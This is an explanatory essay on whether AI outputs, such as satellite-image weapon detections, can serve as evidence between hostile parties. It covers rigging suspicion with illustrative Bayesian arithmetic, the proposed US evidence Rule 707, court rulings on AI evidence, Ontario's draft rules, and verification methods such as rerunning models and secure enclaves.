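# Can AI Outputs Serve as Evidence That Hostile Parties Both Accept?

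## What it means for both sides to accept the same evidence

Courts, war-crimes investigators and arms inspectors have begun to use AI systems on material too large or too faint for people to handle alone, such as satellite images and hours of posted video. An *AI output* is a finding, classification, estimate or report that such a system produces and that somebody openly presents as the system's work. When both sides of a dispute trust the same experts, an AI output raises little beyond the usual questions about accuracy. It raises harder questions between *hostile parties*, who each expect the other to deceive them if it can. The side that an output hurts usually had no part in producing it.

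Suppose two armies have agreed to withdraw their heavy guns from a strip of land between them. Weeks later, one of them publishes a satellite image of the strip, along with the output of its own AI system, which has marked six howitzers under a line of trees and identified them as the other side's. The accused army's high command had ordered every gun out. It thinks its officers obeyed, but it has not counted the guns itself, and field commanders sometimes keep a few back.

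In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who belonged to neither army, published daily bulletins, such as OSCE (2019), listing weapons on the wrong side of agreed withdrawal lines. UNIAN reported their finding that aerial imagery showed 17 self-propelled howitzers near the separatist-held village of Ternove. Kyiv Post reported that the mission's drones had spotted heavy weapons on both sides of the front despite claims that the withdrawal was complete. Thailand and Cambodia, which agreed in late 2025 to pull back rocket systems, then artillery, then tanks, relied more on their own judgement. StratNews Global reported that Thailand would hold 18 captured Cambodian soldiers until it had assessed for itself that Cambodia was complying. Cambodia released images of armour leaving the border, but only two tanks left, according to a Thai press account,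 The Nation's *Cambodia's '3-month peace' plan faces obstacles as distrust persists*.

The AI system is the newer part of the example, and states may soon have a use for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* describes a way to limit US and Russian nuclear forces without on-site visits. Satellites would photograph silos, submarines and air bases, and analysts could use AI to detect, classify and count the bombers in optical and radar images.

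### What the accused side will ask

An army accused on the basis of an image has grounds to doubt that the image is genuine. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes how Russian sources used AI-generated videos to claim control over parts of Ukraine that Russia had not seized. A guilty army can also use this doubt as an excuse, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Both sides can check a disputed image against a second one from another source. When the Cambodian rights group LICADHO first raised the alarm about demolished villages on the Thai border, it used images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which anyone can download, including Thailand. LICADHO's *New Images Show Thailand Razed Hundreds of Homes in Villages Along Border* (2026) later used sharper images to count at least 627 structures,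 all cleared after the ceasefire of December 2025. But the supply of second images depends on the goodwill of the companies that sell them and of their governments. In November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), the US government asked private satellite firms to limit distribution of images of the region because it feared Iran would use them to target American troops. An army accused there might be unable to buy the images it needs to check the evidence.

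The analysis of a genuine image can still be wrong. A system may mistake a decoy, or a seed drill under a tarpaulin, for a howitzer, and a detector trained on images of howitzers in summer may do badly in snow. These mistakes can happen without anyone tampering with the system. Testers can find out how often it makes them through a *validation study*, which tests the system on cases whose true answers they already know.

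The accused side needs to know whether the system would have reported a violation whatever the image showed. An ordinary accuracy test can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the accusers did. They could submit an unrigged version of the system for testing and use a different one to analyze the image. They could also retrain the system, overwrite its answer, or run it on many images and publish only the result they liked. Even if the image is authentic and the tested software is excellent, the accused side may therefore learn very little from the result.

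### Admissibility, weight, and whose acceptance counts

Courts have terms for some of what accepting evidence involves. *Admissibility* is whether a court will consider an item of evidence, and *weight* is how much an admitted item counts towards the finding. *Authenticity* is whether the item is what the party offering it says it is. *Reliability* is whether the method that produced a result is correct often enough to be trusted.

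US federal courts require less proof to authenticate an item than to admit an expert's method. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts those courts' evidence rules, describes both standards. To authenticate an item, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims, but to get an expert's method past the judge, the party must show that the method is more likely than not reliable. A certificate can therefore establish that a printout came from a certain computer process, while the other side remains free to object that the process gives wrong answers. In the example, the court could admit the satellite image but exclude the finding about six howitzers.

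Furman reports that the committee sees two separate problems in AI evidence: acknowledged AI outputs may be unreliable in ways hidden inside a program that no lawyer can cross-examine, and deepfakes raise doubts about authenticity. These problems correspond closely to the accused army's doubts about the analysis and the image, respectively. Its suspicion of rigging could involve either problem. If an officer replaced the system's answer after the run, the document is inauthentic because it is not the system's output. If engineers built the system to find guns everywhere, the output is authentic but the method is worthless.

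A judge may also accept a finding that the losing side rejects. *Acceptance by the judge* means that a court, tribunal or inspectorate relies on the evidence, whether or not the losing side agrees. *Acceptance by the party* means that the side the evidence hurts concedes the finding or acts on it. If a tribunal rules that the guns were there but the army leaves them in place, the judge has accepted the evidence and the party has not. If the army publicly denies the finding but tows the guns away that night, that counts as acceptance by the party because the army acted on the finding.

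A criminal trial does not require the defendant's agreement, because the state can enforce the verdict. Two opposing armies have no such authority over them, or only a weak one, so whether the accused agrees matters much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the agreed rules. This definition understandably focuses on the accuser's confidence, but once a mechanism has produced an accusation, somebody has to persuade the accused, or at least those whose opinion the accused cares about.

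### What AI may have done to the evidence

Rewald, Simon and colleagues divide "AI evidence" into three kinds by what the AI did, in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, a December 2025 article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. *AI-generated* evidence is entirely synthetic, like a deepfake. *AI-modified* evidence is a real recording that someone altered with AI; their example is superresolution satellite imagery, in which software makes a sharp picture out of a grainy one. *AI-surfaced* evidence is material that an AI tool found or collected, for instance by running object recognition over a large archive.

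The picture of the howitzers could be any of these. An image model could have generated the whole scene. The accusing side could have used software to sharpen a real but blurred image, adding detail that the camera never recorded and perhaps making a smear under the trees look as if it had a barrel. Or the system could have picked an unaltered frame out of many thousands. In that case, the accused side's analysts can examine the frame, but not the ones the system passed over.

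The finding itself ("six howitzers, theirs") does not fit neatly into this scheme. It makes a claim about what a frame shows, which is more than pointing to the frame, and it is neither a fake nor an altered recording. The committee's category of acknowledged AI output fits it better. How much this matters depends on whether people can see what the system detected. If a human analyst looks at the frame and plainly sees six howitzers, the AI has only saved time, and the accused can argue about the picture. If the guns show up only as a statistical pattern in radar returns, the claim depends entirely on the system.

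Rewald and colleagues ask for more context than investigators now keep when AI has affected evidence before its collection. The usual *chain of custody* records who held an item and what they did to it, from its making to its use as evidence. They would extend it into a "chain of generation" that also covers the model, the prompts and the training data, though a hostile party will want to know who wrote that record.

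### How suspicion of rigging weakens a good detector

Some arithmetic shows how much the suspicion costs. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

Suppose the accusing side's detector reports a violation in 95% of cases where guns are in the zone and in 2% of cases where none are. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that report. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.95 divided by 0.02, or 47.5. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, the accused command should multiply its prior odds by this ratio. If it initially saw a 20% chance that some of its guns were still in the zone, its prior odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 47.5 gives odds of about 11.9 to 1, or a probability of 92%, so a command that trusted the system would question its officers.

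Now let *f* be the accused side's probability that the accusers rigged the report, so that it would have read "violation" regardless. With probability 1 − *f* the detector works as tested. With probability *f* the accusation comes anyway, guns or no guns. The likelihood ratio becomes

((1 − *f*) × 0.95 + *f*) / ((1 − *f*) × 0.02 + *f*)

The top line hardly changes as *f* grows, because an honest detector would nearly always have reported real guns anyway. The bottom line changes a lot, because false accusations were rare and now have a second, larger source. The formula is the same whether the accusers fix every answer in advance or let the system run and overwrite only its clean results.

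| Suspicion of rigging (*f*) | Likelihood ratio, 95%/2% detector | Belief in a violation, from 20% | Likelihood ratio, perfect detector | Belief in a violation, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 92% | unlimited | 100% |
| 0.01 | 31.9 | 89% | 100 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 67% | 10 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% | 2 | 33% |

The two right-hand columns describe a detector that never errs. Even its report cannot have a likelihood ratio above 1/*f*, because the numerator is a probability and cannot exceed 1, while the denominator cannot fall below *f*. At *f* = 0.1, eliminating every detector error would raise the accused side's belief from 67% to 71%. Halving that side's suspicion of rigging, without changing the detector, would raise it to 78%. Improving accuracy helps more than reducing suspicion only when suspicion is low. Rigging and detector error contribute equally to false accusations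 when *f* is about 2%, the detector's false-alarm rate, and rigging contributes more above that level.

Two reasonable sides can reach very different conclusions from the same image and the same published error rates. The accusers know that they did not rig the report, so they set *f* to zero and move from a starting probability of 20% to 92%. An accused side that also starts at 20% but gives even odds on rigging reaches 32%. The accusation should also make the accused side more suspicious. A command that initially put the chance of rigging at 10% should raise it to about 35% after the accusation, since a rigged system would produce exactly that result.

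Economists have studied this from the persuader's side. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a head of state who commissions a central-bank report to attract a firm's investment. The bank sometimes withstands political pressure and sometimes publishes whatever the leader wants, and the firm cannot tell which. If the economy is equally likely to be good or bad and the bank is independent two times in three, the best possible report, one that would reveal the truth without interference, raises the firm's belief in a good economy from 1/2 to 3/4. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, which is 1/*f* when *f* is one third.

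The firm in this example makes a large investment only if its belief is at least 3/4. If the bank's independence falls even slightly below two thirds, no report can lead the firm to make that investment, and the leader's expected result drops suddenly rather than gradually. Armies act on thresholds too. If the accused command will send its own inspectors only when it thinks a violation is more likely than not, the 95%/2% detector can lead it to do so only if *f* is below about 22%. The arithmetic does not determine the threshold. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven, and that each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

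Lipnowski and colleagues also found that mistrust can benefit the recipient of a report. A leader whose bank is fully trusted commissions a deliberately blurred report, from which the firm gains nothing. With the weaker bank, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed at all, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. By the same reasoning, an army has a motive to disclose more than it would like if it wants its enemy to believe it.

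The accusers cannot overcome suspicion by piling up reports from the same system, and past a certain point more reports weaken their case. At *f* = 0.1, two reports of a violation from two images raise the likelihood ratio from 8.1 to 9.1, but ten out of ten lower it to 6.4. An honest detector that misses one violation in twenty would flag ten real violations in a row only about 60% of the time, whereas a rigged one always would. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculated this effect for police line-ups, using error rates from eyewitness experiments and adding a small chance that the police had run the line-up in a way that pointed every witness to the suspect. If that chance was 1%, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If it was one in ten thousand, ten unanimous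 witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

*Corroboration*, support from other evidence that came about independently, does help. Suppose that a neutral state runs its own detector on its own satellite's images, with the same error rates, and that the accused side sees a separate 10% chance that this state rigged its report. The two ratios now multiply to about 65, and belief in the violation reaches 94%, higher than one detector could raise it even with no suspicion of rigging. The ratios multiply only if the two chances of rigging are separate. If the accused thinks that the neutral state takes orders from its enemy, the second report adds little to the first.

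Very small error rates can also mislead. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when an expert calculates a tiny probability of disaster, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance of a flaw in that argument may be far larger than the figure itself. The paper's test case is risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Similarly, if a maker advertises one false alarm in a million but a government puts the chance of rigging at one in ten, the government has hardly more reason to trust an alarm than if the advertised rate were one in a thousand.

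A side can rig evidence without tampering with anything. If an accusing side has fifty images of an empty zone and an untampered detector, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. It can then publish that image and withhold the other forty-nine. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models an expert who can run extra experiments in private. Listeners who suspect that unfavourable results exist discount what they hear. But if they know the maximum number of extra experiments the expert could have run, the expert can show that nothing is missing by running that many, even uninformative ones, and disclosing every outcome. Two armies could similarly agree in advance how many satellite passes count and require each side to publish the output for every one. This would prevent selective disclosure, but the accused side would still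 have its other reasons for suspicion.

The analysis so far assumes that the accused command is unsure of the facts. If it ordered the guns to stay, it already knows they are there and learns nothing from the report, and the only open question is whether it will admit this. Its allies, its public and any mediator may still be unsure, and each will have its own *f*.

### Four views

There are four main views of how an AI output could settle a question between hostile parties. Draft Rule 707, a proposed US rule on AI evidence, reflects the view that whoever offers an output must first show that the system is reliable, normally through an expert and only in exceptional cases through other proof, such as validation studies. A more permissive view, familiar from international criminal courts, is that judges can admit the output and give it as much weight as independent evidence supports. Many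 who design verification for agreements between states hold that each side must be able to check the output for itself, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers publishing the technical details of verification mechanisms to let rivals stress-test them. Sceptics reply that hostile parties accept only the evidence that suits them. Daley lends this view some support by warning that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

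## Two views from the courts on AI output offered as proof

American courts already have a procedure for specialists whose methods the judge does not understand. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, her opinion rests on enough facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she has applied them reliably to the case. The present wording follows *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, and whether other specialists have reviewed it. Several states, including New York and Washington, still use the older *Frye* test, under which the judge asks whether specialists in the field generally accept the method.

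One view is that an AI output should face the same test, and sometimes it already does. If an analyst for the accusing army testified that six howitzers stood under the trees and said she had relied on the detector, the judge would examine the detector along with the rest of her method. But a party can also offer the output without an expert, either by filing it with a certificate that it came from a certain computer process or by calling a witness who ran the program and knows nothing else about it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition offered by somebody who merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 does not clearly cover either route, so the party may have to meet only the much lower standard for authenticity.

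According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee gave the example of a malpractice suit in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. A doctor who testified to the same conclusion would first have to defend her method, but the report might be admitted without any such defence. The Daily Journal reports that litigants increasingly offer AI analysis without an expert, for instance to establish causation from stock-trading patterns or to decide whether two works in a copyright suit are substantially similar.

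### The redraft of Rule 707

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a first version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. That version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, applied Rule 702's standards to it by cross-reference, and exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", a phrase many readers found vague. In May 2026 the committee considered three rewritten versions and preferred the one described here, which is still a draft.

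Clause (a) applies when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and Rule 702 would govern the same content if it came from a witness. The second condition excludes much routine computer output. At the May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert because it expresses no opinion. Using an AI tool to infer the owner's relationships with other people from that copy is the kind of analysis a human analyst would do.

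Where the clause applies, the party offering the output must show that it meets the same four requirements Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. The output must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the facts of the case. A party with an excellent system could still fail the last requirement. For example, if a detector has a good record on open farmland, someone must still show that it works in woodland before its output there can be treated as reliable.

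The committee argued most about clause (b), which "ordinarily" requires the party to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof for everything except helpfulness, and the draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. One rejected version would always have required an expert to satisfy the judge. Another would also have required an expert at trial, so that the other side had someone to cross-examine. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, argued for flexibility because an expert may become less necessary as the technology develops.

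Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule from the beginning, observed that it requires a party to "provide" an expert, and that parties in pretrial hearings sometimes offer an expert's conclusions in an affidavit. A party could therefore satisfy the judge with an affidavit and then present the output to a jury without an expert testifying.

Clause (c) makes the evidence admissible only if the party offering it gives reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond, but it sets no fixed notice period. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be needed. The last two clauses set the rule's scope. The rule does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance on Google Maps. Its definition of artificial intelligence,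 taken from a 2020 statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition is very broad and might well include a sales forecast in a spreadsheet.

### What a judge would examine

The draft note lists what a judge would usually consider. Two of the factors concern honest mistakes: whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. If the disputed image shows guns in snow, a judge would want to know how many snowy images the developers used in training, and how well the detector did on snowy images left out of training.

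The remaining items bear more on whether the opposing party should suspect a trick. The judge would ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The judge would also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through research licences that allow meaningful testing. The opposing party should also receive information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a party must disclose about a human expert.

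Suppose the accusing army had to preserve the exact version of its detector and the exact image, and the accused army's engineers could run the detector on that image. If an officer had overwritten the answer, the second result would not match the first. Engineers with a licence to use the detector could also test it on pictures of empty woodland to see whether it found howitzers there. Neither test would reveal images that the accusers ran and chose not to publish, unless the records covered every run. Still, in the illustrative arithmetic used earlier, if the accused command's suspicion of rigging falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, its belief in the violation rises from 67% to 89%. An accuracy study by the accusers would do very little to reduce that suspicion, however good the figures.

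Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert explains how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. In a modern image or language model, an optimization procedure sets millions or billions of numbers, and no engineer writes down the rule that results. Most of the systems likely to come before a court are therefore hard to explain in the note's sense, so parties may come to rely mainly on this kind of expert testimony.

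That is defensible, because judges already accept some human expertise on similar terms. An experienced witness who cannot state her method as a formula may still testify if she explains how her experience leads to her conclusion, and a counted error rate is more than many such witnesses can offer. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 on the grounds that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and that parties should not be able to use them to avoid the scrutiny human experts face.

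### A person who can answer questions

On the rival view, a validation study gives only an average over many past cases, whereas a cross-examiner can ask about the case at hand. She can ask which image was put in, whether the program was run more than once, what happened to the first answer, and whether the answer would still be "howitzer" if the barrel were hidden. A human witness also answers under oath while the jurors watch her, and she risks prison if she lies, but a program faces no penalty. In its draft note, the committee concedes that the inability to cross-examine "is a concern" and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

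In *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 Yale Law Journal article, Roth argued that when a jury must rely on a machine's output for the truth of a claim, the machine's credibility needs testing, much as a witness's does. The output may be false because of how people designed or operated the machine or what they fed into it, and it may be so ambiguous that jurors misread it. But the courtroom's traditional tools suit human failings such as lying and poor memory. For machines, she proposed other tools, including access to the program before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs, and, in some cases, testimony from its designers. Roth shares the worry about an unquestioned source, but most of her remedies are ways of testing it. Several have counterparts in the redraft, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes her recommendations as especially influential.

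Jeffrey Bellin, another evidence scholar, proposed in 2026 that courts treat the statements of AI systems as hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does, so they do not treat a machine's output as hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border disputed which side he had been on, and prosecutors produced a Google Earth satellite image with a marker at the recorded coordinates. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, and that concerns about the machine's accuracy should be handled under the rules on authentication.

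If courts treated AI statements as hearsay, the printed finding "six howitzers, theirs" would be inadmissible by default. The accusers would need an analyst to testify to her own opinion. Rule 703 would let her rely on the output if other experts in her field reasonably would, but it strictly limits what she could tell the jury about it. The Supreme Court has been wary of experts who merely repeat someone else's findings. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as Furman recounts, it held that a forensic expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by disclosing another analyst's testimonial statements to the jury. Someone who reads out a chatbot's conclusion is in a similar position. The comparison fits language models best, because their reports read like letters from an absent consultant.

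The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is a weak answer to Bellin, because nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and courts usually exclude her statement unless an exception applies. The exceptions are a bigger problem for Bellin's proposal. Rule 807, for example, admits hearsay that the judge finds sufficiently trustworthy given the circumstances and any corroboration. A party with a thoroughly tested detector would invoke it, and the judge would again have to read validation studies.

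A human witness also adds the least in cases that depend most on the AI output. If the guns appear only as a pattern in radar returns, she has no independent opinion to give. She can vouch for the system's record and be cross-examined on it, but that dispute is about how the system was tested, not about her own judgment of the evidence.

Cross-examination is also limited between hostile parties because it depends on a court's power to compel testimony and punish lying. No judge can order the accusing army's engineers to appear before the accused army or jail them for lying to it. Any engineer who did appear would be vouching for their own army's program.

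### Two rulings from 2024

Two state courts have faced these difficulties. In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert calculated what the trust had lost by keeping a property in the Bahamas and used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his figures. He could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it arrived at its answer.

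The court itself asked the chatbot, on three computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021 would be worth. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3%, which many damages experts would accept in an estimate, but the question required only arithmetic on published prices. The court reasoned that any variation called the tool's reliability into question. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing before a judge admits it.

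*Weber* supports both sides of the argument. The court ran a reproducibility test of the kind that the draft note on Rule 707 recommends, and needed only three computers and one question. But the expert's inability to account for his use of the chatbot came out because he was a witness and had to answer questions. If the output had been filed with a certificate instead, there would have been no witness to question. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes what seems to be a similar case, a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

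In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in King County, Washington, the defendant offered AI-enhanced video as evidence. Prosecutors had charged him over a 2021 shooting outside a bar, part of which a bystander had filmed on a phone. The defence hired a video producer, who used commercial AI software to sharpen the footage. The prosecution's forensic video analyst compared the result with the original and testified that the software had added and changed detail. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and the software had generated all the extra ones.

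The judge in *Puloka* excluded the enhanced video under *Frye*, finding that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. He also feared that the video would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial over a process that nobody could review. The prosecution could question the defence's live witness, but he did not know what videos the developers had trained the software on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. The defence could therefore have met a requirement for human testimony without the prosecution learning how the software worked. The surviving original did help the prosecution, because its own analyst could compare the two versions.

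### Whether courts need a new rule

A third position, which the Department of Justice has pressed hardest, is that judges can manage with the rules they have. The department's letter to the committee, according to Law360, argued that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the department on the committee, told the May meeting that judges can use their general power over the presentation of evidence under Rule 611 to demand an expert when they want one. In her view, people anticipated a problem with litigants offering AI evidence without an expert, but courts had not yet encountered it.

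*Weber* and *Puloka* lend this position some support, since both judges dealt with AI evidence under the century-old *Frye* test. But an expert had testified in both cases, and Rule 707 addresses cases in which none does. Roth told the committee that a judge today could admit a program's analysis of a phone through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Owens reported that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. According to Law360, civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value.

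Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, Furman's report counts three that supported the published draft without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes, and 27 that opposed it. Some opponents feared that the rule would make things worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the aim but argues that the text would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. This objection has force against the published version, which could be read as inviting parties to offer AI output without an expert, but it is weaker against a redraft that ordinarily requires one.

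Another complaint was that Rule 702 is the wrong model. One submission in the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that every reader would have to translate language about human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms, and urged the committee to write standards for machine opinions directly. Capra replied that an expert often presents AI evidence, and if machine opinions had their own standards, her testimony would have to satisfy two different standards at once. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) describes lawyers at that month's first hearing as sceptical of the draft.

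In criminal cases, the dispute follows the parties' interests fairly closely, as one might expect of hostile parties. Prosecutors, who would often be the ones to offer AI analysis, want no new rule, while the defenders whose clients that analysis would hurt want one. The defenders' request for a reliability test suggests that people who have AI outputs used against them see some value in it.

On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for a second round of comment. It put Rule 707 on the agenda of its autumn meeting, together with a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, and planned panels of AI experts and practising litigators. Members especially wanted to hear how a party might show that an AI conclusion is reliable. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether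 the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them so that they guide courts and remain workable for litigants. PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists the autumn meeting for October 15 in Boston and the parent committee's next meeting for January 5, 2027. The parent committee must approve any new draft before it is published.

The prospects for proposed FRE 707 look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says the work is bogged down by concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee persists, no version could take effect for more than three years from May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, federal judges will have to improvise when an AI output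 is offered without an expert, and they may well disagree with one another.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario has taken a different route for its civil courts. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules from a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal. The committee had submitted them to the attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026. The draft rules cover acknowledged AI evidence, which is material that a party discloses was wholly or partly produced by an AI system. A court may require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence that the result is valid and reliable.

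The American redraft requires the party offering AI output to prove its reliability in every case the rule covers, whereas Ontario's draft would let judges decide how much proof to demand. Ontario's draft also covers bias in more detail, both bias from unrepresentative samples and bias prohibited by the province's human rights code. It presumes that undisclosed AI-generated material is inadmissible once a court has identified it, so a party that hides its use of AI would be worse off than one that admits it.

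The most interesting difference concerns prompts, which the American note covers only under the general heading of inputs. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity, or *lack* of productivity, with that of colleagues. The two prompts would produce materially different answers from the same records, and an opponent who sees only the answer cannot tell which prompt produced it. The accused army has the same problem if its accusers asked their system to "find the howitzers" in an image instead of asking what, if anything, was there.

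Lawyers object that prompts can reveal their strategy and may be privileged. Ontario's draft would therefore not give the other side a right to see them. A party could choose whether to disclose its prompts, but as Lauwers puts it, "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence". The judge could exclude an output because the prompts might have distorted it, even without knowing what they said.

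## The view that each side must be able to check the output itself

An Ontario judge who suspects that a prompt distorted an output could exclude the evidence. Two armies have no judge who can do that, so people who design verification for agreements between states start from what the accused side can confirm for itself. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes the aim as letting one side run agreed code on its private data and show the result, while the other can be certain that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. The accused army would then not have to trust its enemy about the computation. The methods range from handing over files to mathematical proof, and each removes some grounds for suspicion but leaves others.

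### Rerunning the analysis

The accusing army can hand over the image file and a copy of its detector. If the accused army's analysts run the detector on the image and also get a count of six howitzers, they can rule out that the accuser changed the detector's output. The accuser could still have forged the image or picked it from many.

Rerunning a neural network may not reproduce its original output exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to control this variation. The armies would also need to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a mismatch, since a gun's score could be barely above the detector's threshold on one machine and below it on another.

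Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Sharing the file would show the accused army how much detail the satellite records. Sharing the detector would help that army even more, because its engineers could try nets, paint and parking angles against their own copy until they found a combination that the detector missed. The accusers could share only the image and let the other side examine it by eye and with its own software, but that works only if people can see the guns in it.

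### What courts have let litigants see

A court can order a party to hand over its software, and litigants have asked for such orders for years. Cen, Ismael and Zheng, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, explain why these requests often fail. The party that controls the system argues that its opponent has not shown a need for access, which the opponent cannot do without access.

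American courts have disagreed about whether defendants may examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates likelihood ratios from DNA evidence. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused a defendant access, reasoning that published articles and patents already described the method and that validation studies supported it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies.

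The defendant in *Pickett* could point to a problem found in FST, a program based on the same method. Auditors who read FST's source code found that it left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation did not disclose this choice, which later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Rerunning FST on the same sample would have reproduced the error, so finding it required reading the code.

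In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, although the defendant could not examine how the program calculated it. The court thought it was enough that he could check the inputs about himself and dispute the score. It also relied on earlier validation studies, but required a written warning that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. An army in his position could confirm that the image showed the right strip of land, but could not find out why the detector had labeled a shape as a gun.

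Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so that a party can protect what it considers most sensitive and still let its opponent run a real test. For example, the accused army may not need a copy of the detector if it can test the detector under conditions that neither side can manipulate.

### Code that both sides inspect before it runs

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so that even the company operating the machine cannot read them. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a digital fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Before sending any data, an outside party can compare this fingerprint with the one it expects, which is called *attestation*. Two parties can therefore agree on a program, confirm that the enclave is running only that program, and each send in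 secrets that the other never sees.

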